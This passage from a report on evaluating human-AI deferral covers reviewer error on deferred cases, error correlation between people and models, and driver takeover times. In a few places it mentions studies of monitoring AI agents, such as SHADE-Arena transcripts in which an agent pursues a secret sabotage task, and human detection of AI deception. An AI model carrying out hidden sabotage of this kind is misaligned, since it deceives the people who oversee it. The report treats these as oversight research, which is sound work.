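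### Why a notice helped in one study and not in the other

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Bondi and colleagues reported accuracy. In the clinical study, too, accuracy under deferral did not differ significantly from accuracy without AI, but the type of error changed. Half of the 80 wildlife pictures contained an animal, so a participant who became more reluctant to report one would have missed more animals and raised fewer false alarms, perhaps with the same accuracy. Bondi and colleagues do not report the rate of missed animals for each message, so a shift like the clinicians' could be hidden in their results.

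The number of answers per case may explain the rest. A deferral notice on a wildlife picture applies to the whole picture, and nothing else on the screen suggests an answer. A clinician sees the deferral next to scores for other conditions. If the model gives pneumonia 88 and heart failure 20 but defers on COPD, a hurried clinician may prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia without checking for COPD.

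Jabbour and colleagues conjecture that clinicians may have read a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this, or that they may have given more weight to conditions with a visible score because those came to mind more easily (availability bias). The results fit both explanations, since both predict fewer treatments for the deferred condition. The first would call for a clearer message, while the second might call for withholding all three scores whenever one is unreliable, which would also withhold some good advice.

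The participants differed too. The people judging wildlife pictures were close to guessing and had little relevant knowledge, so a prompt to look harder could plausibly help them. Clinicians have a routine for such patients, and a deferral notice may disrupt it. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder under deferral than without AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4), but there is no sign that this improved their decisions. Bondi and colleagues' conjecture that a warning of difficulty improves concentration therefore doesn't easily extend to clinicians.

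Neither study varied the number of answers or the kind of participant, so we can't tell which difference matters most. I would guess the number of answers, except that the effect was nearly absent among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before.

### What else is in the pile

Both studies looked at the message that comes with a case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the mix of cases a policy hands over. They argue that a policy trained on few examples of a class will tend to defer cases of that class, so the human receives a long run of similar cases.

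Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. A learning-to-defer method had deferred all the images, and the researchers had removed those of poor quality. One group received equal numbers of each class, another received 90% smooth galaxies, and a third received 90% non-smooth. Everyone received the same instructions and no feedback during the task on whether their answers were right.

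| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The approximate values can be calculated from the others. People who were given mostly one class of galaxy did worse on that class, and their overall accuracy was about ten points lower than the balanced group's. But they had not become worse at telling galaxies apart. When both classes count equally, the three groups score about 74%, 75% and 72%.

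How readily people gave each answer changed with the mix of images. The figures imply that participants called 57% of the images smooth when 90% of them were, and 39% when only 10% were. They seem to have expected something nearer an even split and adjusted their answers towards it. Pesenti and colleagues compare this with students who start to doubt themselves after marking "B" five times in a row. In the two lopsided groups, participants who switched answers after a long streak were more often wrong to do so. This analysis was exploratory, and Pesenti and colleagues don't consider it conclusive.

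Participants were better at the rare class, which runs against the well-known finding from visual search that people tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans. The two findings may not conflict, because experienced screeners know that weapons are rare, whereas these participants did not know what mix to expect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they have not tested whether this helps.

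The mix of cases in a real deferred pile would depend on the data. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of galaxy rare in the training images, that class came to make up about 90% of the deferred images under two deferral methods and 67% under another. Their chest X-rays were naturally unbalanced, with a collapsed lung in only 3.2% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the three methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. If collapsed lungs were equally rare among the test images, they would make up roughly 12% to 15% of the deferred pile, so the radiologist would see a more balanced mix than in the original stream of patients.

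In the galaxy experiment, similar groups of people gave different answers to the same kind of image depending on the mix of other images they saw. Answers recorded on a balanced set can therefore differ from those a reviewer would give on an unbalanced one, even if nothing on the screen mentions a model.

Pesenti and colleagues also describe a more encouraging 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. People who worked on cases that a model had deferred felt more capable and more satisfied with the task than people who received randomly chosen cases.

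### What a deferral does to later advice

When a model advises and a person decides, as in the clinical system, a deferral can also affect cases on which the model gives advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. In one group, an AI adviser announced that it would advise selectively and then gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions, while in the other group it always advised. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people changed their answer to follow it.

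People who rated their own financial expertise highly (roughly the top 30%) followed the selective adviser 53.3% of the time and the constant one 38.2% of the time. Everyone else followed the selective adviser slightly less often than the constant one (68.1% against 73.4%). The effect differed significantly between the two groups, but the drop in the second group was not significant by itself.

Before the first missing piece of advice, self-rated experts in both groups followed advice about equally often when their own answer was wrong. Afterwards, the rate fell to 41.4% with the constant adviser but held up at 67.2% with the selective one. Occasionally withholding advice seems to have kept experts from starting to ignore it. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts ignore advice because weighing one recommendation after another takes effort, and experts reported less mental effort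 with the selective adviser. But in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point gap in acceptance.

The advice in this experiment was always sound and was withheld at random, so the experiment does not show how well people decide the cases on which the adviser withholds advice. It does suggest that scoring deferred cases alone could understate the value of deferral for some users and overstate it for others. Jabbour and colleagues' figures for visible predictions (83% with deferral, 81% without) are consistent with a small benefit of this kind, but they did not test that difference.

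### Short tasks without patients

All four experiments were online tasks, and most took well under an hour. Bondi and colleagues paid participants £7 to look at pictures for 20 to 30 minutes, and careless answers harmed no one. Such tasks are good for showing that a message or a mix of cases can change people's answers, because participants differ only in what the experimenter shows them. They are much less reliable for estimating the size of the change. Someone who sorts camera-trap pictures every week may stop noticing a deferral notice after a few days, and the gain of 3.5 points would then disappear.

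Experience might also reduce the harm found among clinicians. Missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% under deferral among the 181 who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Jabbour and colleagues ran no significance tests on these subgroups because the study was too small.

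Vignettes prevent clinicians from doing much of what they normally do when they are unsure. A doctor who doubts whether a patient has COPD can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might catch a condition the model had left undecided. In real work, interruptions and other patients might also make a missing score easier to overlook. Jabbour and colleagues expect that greater pressure to be right could change how much clinicians rely on the model, but they do not predict in which direction. Their participants could also pause the survey and return to it later, which clinicians cannot do when a patient is struggling to breathe.

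## Error rates on the hardest cases left to the human

The formula for team error uses the human's error rate on deferred cases, but a hospital usually knows only how often its radiologists are wrong overall. The overall rate understates their error on deferred cases if the policy defers cases that people also find hard. In the wildlife experiment, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had misclassified.

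Human errors can be concentrated in a small share of cases. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) describes a task in which over 68% of the human errors fell in a region containing 10% of the cases. Two features were enough to identify the region. If a reviewer with this pattern is wrong on 5% of all cases, the error rate is 34% inside the region and under 2% outside it. If a policy deferred only the cases in this region, the reviewer would get about a third of them wrong, despite being 95% accurate overall.

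### Joint failure and error correlation

Let m be the model's error rate over all cases and h the human's, each working alone. Then:

Human error given deferral = human errors on deferred cases ÷ deferred cases

Joint failure rate = cases that both get wrong ÷ all cases

Error correlation = (joint failure rate − m × h) ÷ √(m(1 − m) × h(1 − h))

Team error already includes the human's error rate on deferred cases. If the model and the human made errors independently, both would fail on a fraction m × h of cases, where m and h are their individual error rates, and their error correlation would be 0. The correlation is 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones.

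Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected the data needed for these calculations. They took 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans or deception by AI systems. They recruited 416 people online to answer them, some unaided and some with a model's help. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The table compares the unaided answers with those of Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The figures in brackets are those expected if the errors were independent.

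| | Humans right | Humans wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% (40.8%) | 15.5% (24.5%) |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% (21.7%) | 22.0% (13.0%) |

Suppose a policy deferred exactly the questions that Sonnet got wrong, which were 34.7% of the total. The humans were wrong on 37.5% of all questions, so the predicted team error based on that average would be 13.0% (0.347 × 0.375). The actual team error would be 22.0%, because the humans were wrong on 63% of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

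No deferral policy can do better than that 22.0% with these answers, since on those questions neither party has the right one. The most that deferral could gain over Sonnet alone is 12.7 percentage points, compared with 21.7 if the errors were independent. When human and model have the same error rate, e, the largest possible gain is:

e × (1 − e) × (1 − error correlation)

An error correlation of 0.4 removes 40% of the gain that independent errors would allow. Sonnet and the humans had similar error rates, and their error correlation in the table is 0.39.

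Real policies gain less, because they have to guess which questions the human will get right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the team's accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

### How far the errors coincide

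The overlap in errors is large on other material too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. They collected three to five answers per question from a pool of 420 lay people, and used the most common of 20 answers from the model GPT-5-mini. They excluded one source that the model answered almost perfectly, which left 952 test questions. On these, the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. The majority answer was right and the model's wrong on only 8.9% of questions, less than a third of the model's errors.

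Xu and colleagues also examined the questions that a confidence threshold would defer. They took the 10% of questions in each dataset on which the model was least confident (20% for BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning puzzles), which left 122 test questions.

| Questions | Accuracy of individual raters |
|---|---|
| All test questions | 43.5% |
| Low model confidence | 28.4% |
| Low confidence, model right | 43.5% |
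| Low confidence, model wrong | 19.3% |

Part of the 15-point drop comes from the extra BIG-Bench questions, which people found difficult at any level of model confidence. If the full test set had the same mix of sources as the 122 questions, individual accuracy on it would be about 39%. The remaining drop of nearly 11 points comes from harder questions within each source.

The model was right on 37.7% of these questions, so deferring all of them to one unaided person would probably not have helped, and might have made the results worse. The participants were lay people, and specialists might have done much better on the scientific questions. Participants could consult the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. If some copied from a similar model, that would have increased the overlap.

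Results for photographs are similar. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared people with image classifiers on 4,800 photographs with varying amounts of added noise. It estimated correlations between confidence scores, which are related to error correlations but not the same. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. For errors, Shi and colleagues also found a lower correlation between humans and a model (0.41) than between two models (0.60). A second human reader may therefore add less than expected on cases the first reader found hard.

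Vision researchers often use a related measure, error consistency (Cohen's κ):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree here if both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) calculates chance agreement as the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. For the table above, chance agreement is 53.8%, observed agreement is 71.8%, and κ is 0.39. On images unlike those the models had trained on, *LAION-C* (2025) found κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for different models paired with people.

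*Beyond accuracy* (2020) points out that the accuracy of the two observers limits the values κ can take, so a κ from an easy test is hard to compare with one from a difficult test. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals and concluded that the gap between humans and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to separate one model from another. A vendor that claims its model complements radiologists better than a competitor's should therefore report a confidence interval with its κ.

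A more accurate model may not solve the problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between a human's and a model's errors under which the two together beat either alone. Current models did not meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

Showing people the model's answers can increase the overlap between their errors and the model's. When Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which raises the joint failure rate from 22.0% to 27.6%. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and could not confirm random assignment, so differences between the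 groups may explain part of the fall.

Xu and colleagues tried something similar with two suggestions on the 122 low-confidence questions. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Without help, people had answered only 19.3% of the latter correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Neither study found a clear benefit on the model's errors, where a human is most needed.

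### Hard for the model, hard for people, or disputed

A case can be hard for the model and easy for people. Steyvers and colleagues show photographs that all six human judges identified correctly and with high confidence, although at most one of five classifiers did. Deferral is most valuable on such cases. Steyvers and colleagues also show photographs that nearly all the people misidentified and nearly all the classifiers got right, and deferring those would do harm.

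Low confidence identifies the cases that are hard for a model only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. On the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues studied, every confidence score they tried was close to random at separating right answers from wrong ones. One of those datasets had unusually good potential for deferral. It consists of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent receives a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Either the human or the model, but not both, was right on 60% of the transcripts, compared with about 51% expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Their errors may therefore have been slightly negatively correlated, but a confidence threshold could not take advantage of this.

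Finding cases that are hard for people requires several human answers per case and a correct answer from another source. Radiologists may disagree about a faint tumour, for example, but a biopsy can show who was right. On a disputed case, qualified people still disagree after they have had enough time and all the available information, and no further test can resolve the disagreement. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't distinguish a hard case from a disputed one. A practical check is to give the reviewers more time, more records or a specialist's opinion and see whether their answers converge.

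Consensus labels are least reliable on disputed cases because they depend on who happened to be on the panel. Suppose 95% of qualified readers would call an image abnormal. Two separate panels of three, each deciding by majority vote, would disagree about 1% of the time. If only 55% of readers would call it abnormal, the panels would disagree 49% of the time. Whether a reviewer's answer on that image counts as an error is then close to chance, however skilled the reviewer is.

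The rule for assigning labels can also be disputed. Xu and colleagues asked people whether the AI's behaviour in each SHADE-Arena transcript was suspicious, but they labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent had completed its harmful task and harmless otherwise. An agent that attempted sabotage and failed would therefore count as harmless, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. This makes the high rate of disagreement on these transcripts harder to interpret.

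Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be accurate, backed by experts or curated answer keys. But 800 of their questions ask which of two replies a particular participant preferred, so a rater with different taste counts as wrong. The raters also did not see the earlier conversation the participant had seen.

Labeling errors inflate the joint failure rate in particular, because when the label is wrong, a human and a model who both give the right answer both count as wrong. If a tenth of the labels in the two-by-two table were wrong and both parties had answered all those questions correctly, almost half of the 22.0% joint failure rate would come from labeling errors. This is the worst case under the 90% rule and is unlikely, but it is a reason to check the labels of joint failures before blaming the reviewers. It is better to report disputed cases separately, with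 the split of expert opinion instead of an error rate.

### Reporting the error that remains

An evaluation of a deferral policy should break down human error on deferred cases in three ways:

- **Difficulty:** the model's confidence, and the share of other people who get the case wrong. The people who define the bands should not be the ones whose errors are reported, because bad luck would then put cases in the "hard" band and inflate its error rate.
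- **Novelty:** whether the case comes from a new clinic, a new type of scanner or a kind of patient who is rare in the training data.
- **Severity:** how much harm a wrong answer would do, with missed dangers counted separately from false alarms.

Breaking results down by severity can reverse a judgement about whether AI assistance helps. Shi and colleagues tested their two forms of AI assistance on a dataset of plans for household and other AI agents. Both raised human accuracy on safe plans but lowered it on detailed unsafe plans, from 89.7% to 81.2% with one method and to 84.9% with the other.

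Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, come close to this kind of report. They simulated a deferral policy using decisions that German radiologists had recorded in routine screening. On scans from two clinics that had supplied no training data, radiologists alone found 87.2% of the cancers and the simulated team of radiologists and AI found 89.8%. Leibig and colleagues also broke this share down by tumour size, breast density, clinic and scanner manufacturer, and it did not fall significantly in any subgroup. Vara, which developed the AI system, funded the work.

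These figures are for the whole team, so they don't measure how often radiologists erred on the deferred scans. The dataset also contains only cancers that screening detected. Two radiologists read each scan, and a cancer that both missed could not enter the data. The cases hardest for people are therefore absent, along with any joint failures among them.

To illustrate what a fuller report could contain, suppose a hospital tests its radiologists on 900 deferred scans, 300 from each of three bands.

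| Band | Share of deferred scans in practice | Errors in 300 trials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most readers find it easy | 90% | 6 | 2% |
| Many readers find it hard | 9% | 30 | 10% |
| Unlike the training images | 1% | 120 | 40% |
| **Mean, weighted by share** | | | **3.1%** |
| **Worst band** | | | **40%** |

### Do hard cases exaggerate the danger?

The hospital's radiologists made 156 errors in 900 trials, or 17.3%. Someone defending the policy could fairly object that this is alarming only because the hospital filled a third of the test with scans that make up 1% of the deferred pile. The remedy is to multiply each band's error rate by its real share and add up the results:

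0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 40% = 3.1%

Leibig and colleagues used weights for the same purpose, because their test data contained far more cancers than a screening population would. With weighting, oversampling hard cases does not bias the results, and it gives a much more precise estimate for the rare band. A random sample of 900 deferred scans would contain only about nine unusual ones.

A report should still give the error rate for the worst band alongside the weighted mean. If an error on an unusual scan does 20 times as much harm as any other error, the 1% of scans that are unusual account for 13% of the errors but 75% of the harm.

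Reweighting assumes that people's error rate in each band stays the same whatever the mix of cases, and this assumption can fail badly. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. The table compares their decisions with those made on the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

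| | Ordinary screening | Half with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 61% | 81% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98% | 67% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the test and became more willing to report it. The radiologists also had no access to earlier images or patient histories, which may explain some of the difference. If 1% of women in a screening programme have cancer, reweighting the results from the enriched test gives a prediction that radiologists will recall about 33% of all women for further examination, while the rates from ordinary screening give less than 3%. Reweighting corrects for the number of hard cases but can't undo their effect on the reader. A safer design mixes a few hard cases into an otherwise realistic deferred pile, though the test will take longer.

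### When no errors occur

The rarest bands are also the ones where a small test is most likely to find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence. It is close to 3 ÷ n:

| Error-free trials | Upper bound on the error rate |
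|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is a real case from the study by Xu and colleagues, where the majority of unaided raters was right on all four low-confidence questions from one deception dataset. A majority that is wrong on half of such questions could still get all four right by chance. Xu and colleagues advise caution with groups of questions this small.

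Showing that reviewers err on fewer than 0.1% of cases in some band takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 answers from three radiologists are not, because a gap in one radiologist's knowledge affects a thousand of them.

Collecting so many cases can be the main obstacle. If the hospital's policy defers 20% of scans and 1% of the deferred scans are unlike the training images, one scan in 500 belongs to that band, so finding 3,000 would take 1.5 million scans. With 100 error-free trials in the band, the hospital could say that the band adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the mean error on deferred scans, but the risk of a wrong reading for a patient whose scan falls in the band could still be 3%.

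## Recovery time, switching cost and queues

When a car returns control to its driver 200 metres from a crashed vehicle, even the right manoeuvre can come too late. Error rates on deferred cases don't show this, so evaluating a deferral policy for time-critical work also requires measuring recovery time, the time from the handover request until the human has brought the situation back within safe limits.

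Recovery time has four parts:

Recovery time = noticing + understanding + acting + stabilizing

A driver who is reading has to notice the alarm, look up and understand why it sounded. Acting is the time the driver takes to choose a response and begin the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. Stabilizing lasts from that movement until the car is back at a safe speed and distance. The stages overlap, since people often start braking before they fully understand the problem, but separating them helps show where time is lost. For example, a louder alarm shortens only the time it takes to notice it.

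The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. Driving researchers usually measure it up to the collision that would happen at unchanged speed, which slightly overstates it. At 100 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and has no room to swerve must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before that collision would happen.

### Why a mean is not enough

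What matters for safety is how often people recover in time:

Timely recovery = probability that recovery time is below the time budget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system hands over with a short alarm and recovery times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The median is 6 seconds and the log standard deviation is 0.5. A second design adds a spoken explanation, which slows most people down by a second but leaves fewer of them confused, so its median is 7 seconds and its log standard deviation is 0.2.

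| | Short alarm | Alarm with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery time | 6.8 s | 7.1 s |
| Handovers that overrun a 10 s budget | 15% | 4% |
| Handovers that overrun a 15 s budget | 3% | under 0.01% |

With the short alarm, people recover faster on average, in well under 10 seconds, but they still recover too late in about one handover in seven. They would need 19 seconds to recover in time in 99% of handovers.

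A deferral policy affects the budget because it determines when the system hands over. With a more cautious threshold, the system might request a handover five seconds earlier and cut the overruns with the short alarm from 15% to 3%. It would also hand over some situations that it would have resolved by itself in those five seconds, so coverage would fall. A risk–coverage curve would show only the fall in coverage.

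### How long drivers take

Conditionally automated cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%. Takeover time therefore includes the time the driver takes to notice the request, understand the situation and act, but not the time to stabilize the car afterwards.

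The broadest figures in the review come from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives them 10 on the road, both of which look ample compared with that average.

That impression is misleading, partly because the distributions have long right tails. In Eriksson and Stanton's study of non-urgent handovers, individual takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Takeover time also depends on circumstances. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Liang and colleagues counted 23 factors that influence takeover time and noted that they are so entangled that their effects are difficult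 to compare across studies.

Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they are given more time. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Not every study shows this pattern, but it is common enough to make the calculation for the two alarms optimistic, because that calculation assumed the same recovery times for 10-second and 15-second budgets. To measure how often people overrun a 15-second budget, an evaluator should test them with that budget.

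Longer budgets stop helping at some point, because a driver who receives a request long before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The suitable length also depends on speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive budget, which adds a buffer to the takeover time the car predicts for this driver in this situation. The car can also lengthen the budget by slowing down, since a hazard 7 seconds away at 100 km/h is almost 9 seconds away at 80 km/h.

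### After the first input

Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that various studies recommended with the takeover times in the same studies. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the budgets left an average of 6 seconds after that. Drivers thus needed, or at least benefited from, more than twice as much time after their first input as before it, so a test that ends at the first input leaves out most of the recovery.

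Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, looked at this remainder in a driving simulator. Each of 57 drivers experienced nine takeovers on a motorway at 100 km/h, in three levels of traffic and with three versions of a memory task to distract them. The request always came 7 seconds before the car would hit a crash site ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past it. The researchers divided the 7 seconds into three intervals:

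- **Takeover time**, up to the first conscious input.
- **Safety buffer**, from the first input until the driver has finished braking or changed lanes.
- **Comfort buffer**, the time left over after that.

Recovery time here is approximately the takeover time plus the safety buffer. A positive comfort buffer means the driver recovered within the budget.

Safety and comfort were best when the two buffers together lasted about 5 to 6 seconds. Because the budget was fixed at 7 seconds, only drivers who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had that much time left. These drivers may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled, or because the traffic was light, so the experiment can't show that cars should give every driver 5 to 6 seconds after the first input. Slow drivers might not reach the same level even with more time. An experiment by Li and colleagues varied the buffer directly,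 from 3 to 6 seconds. All its takeovers succeeded, and drivers liked 4 seconds best.

The memory task in the 57-driver experiment shows why researchers should measure the driving as well as ask drivers about it. The task significantly reduced the smallest time-to-collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed), so the cars came closer to crashing. Drivers also felt less satisfied and more at risk, but they did not ask for significantly more time. A survey that asked only whether 7 seconds was enough would therefore have missed the effect.

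### Fast takeovers and good ones

Researchers judge takeover quality by measures such as the smallest time-to-collision, the hardest braking, the largest steering movement and the driver's own ratings. The 2026 review found 38 such indicators and no agreed standard. Some of these indicators conflict. For example, a driver who brakes as hard as possible keeps a large distance from the obstacle and scores well on time-to-collision, but may be hit from behind.

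Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that speed of response has the same problem. A driver can achieve a short takeover time by braking abruptly, which leaves the drivers behind less time to react. Their data, apparently from the same simulator sessions, suggest that speed and quality depend on different things. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflex movements. The quality of what they did next depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands.

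*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats reaction time as only a weak predictor of how well people control the car. It models the first seconds after a handover using three human limits: imprecise perception of distance, a strong response to objects that approach fast, and a delay between deciding and moving. The model updates its estimate of each limit as the person drives. In a test with 41 people, it detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions without this updating. A car with such a model could keep helping after the handover, for instance by adding to the driver's braking, which would change how much recovery time the driver needs.

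A deferral policy that scores well on takeover time alone may therefore be startling people into fast, poor reactions. To detect this, an evaluation has to run until the situation is stable and count harm to others, such as the driver behind.

### Tests that people see coming

Participants in a takeover experiment know that a takeover is coming. In the Delft simulator, drivers first practised for ten minutes. Each request then arrived at a random time 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started, so drivers could not predict the exact moment but could still be ready. Liang, Kästle and colleagues excluded 16 of 513 takeovers because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press a button. The drivers who took control early were not surprised by the request.

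This readiness mainly shortens the time needed to notice and understand the request. On a real motorway, the request may come after months without one, while the driver is thinking about something else. Similarly, an airline pilot who knows that a simulator session will include an engine failure can prepare the response in advance. Response times to an announced event are best read as a lower limit on the time the same person would need when caught off guard.

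An unannounced event is hard to repeat because participants who have experienced one will expect another. With 57 drivers and nine takeovers each, at most 57 of the 513 takeovers can be a driver's first surprise. By the error-free-trials rule, even 57 surprises without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of about 5%.

Takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, according to Liang and colleagues. They compared Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.72 seconds with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported, which averaged 1.14 seconds. But the drivers, their other tasks and the urgency may have differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. It would be risky to infer that simulators generally overstate recovery times.

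### What happens on real roads

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of ordinary drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise them at all times. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

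In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it, so the danger usually kept growing for a while after a human had taken control.

This follows partly from the mechanics of braking. If the gap is s and the car is closing at speed c, time-to-collision is s ÷ c. It starts to rise only when the car slows down, relative to the vehicle in front, by more than:

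c² ÷ s

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, time-to-collision is 4 seconds, and it keeps falling until the relative deceleration exceeds 1.25 m/s². A driver whose foot has just reached the brake is not yet slowing the car that much. In the takeovers that involved braking, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

The 78.5% is less alarming than it sounds, because if time-to-collision is still falling at the moment of the switch, the later minimum will be lower even if the fall lasts only a fraction of a second. Across all takeovers in which the car was approaching a vehicle ahead, the median minimum time-to-collision dropped from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds, which still leaves plenty of time. The worrying cases are a small group. Wang and Zhou examined 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand and found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching the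 vehicle in front. In 40% of those, time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

Wang and Zhou also estimated how long the conflict lasted. They counted it as resolved once, for at least a second, the car had stopped closing on the vehicle in front or time-to-collision had returned to its earlier level. The median for the 2,031 closing cases was 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds. A lognormal distribution through those two points would have a log standard deviation of about 1.25, compared with 0.5 for the short alarm. Real recovery times may vary much more than in the invented example, which would make the mean even less informative.

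These results mostly describe the last part of recovery. Drivers often took over without a request because they disliked what the car was doing. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began braking or steering before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. Drivers who intervene unprompted have already noticed the problem, so these recordings can't show how much more time someone responding to an alarm would need.

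### The cost of switching

Even a handover that goes well takes up the human's time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, studied robots that learn a task from a human supervisor and ask for help when they are unsure. The supervisor has other work to do and has to interrupt it, take control and understand the situation. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as:

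B = L × C + D

L is the latency of one switch, C is the number of switches in either direction, and D is the time the supervisor spends in control. The unit of time is one action. Each intervention includes one switch to the supervisor and one back to the robot, so ten interventions of two actions each total 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each total 4L + 20.

The supervisor performs 20 actions in both cases, so coverage is the same and a risk–coverage curve doesn't distinguish the two policies. But if a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 in one case and 40 in the other.

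LazyDAgger reduces the number of switches by making it harder for the robot to take back control. In SafeDAgger, the method it builds on, a classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the supervisor's. Control changes hands whenever this prediction crosses a threshold, so it can go back and forth within a few actions. LazyDAgger uses the same test to call the supervisor, but returns control only when the robot's proposed actions are much closer to the supervisor's actual actions. A thermostat that switches on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching in the same way.

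Hoque and colleagues compared the two methods, with ten trials each, on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The burden in the table is the total for each method's ten trials.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor actions | 34 | 43 |
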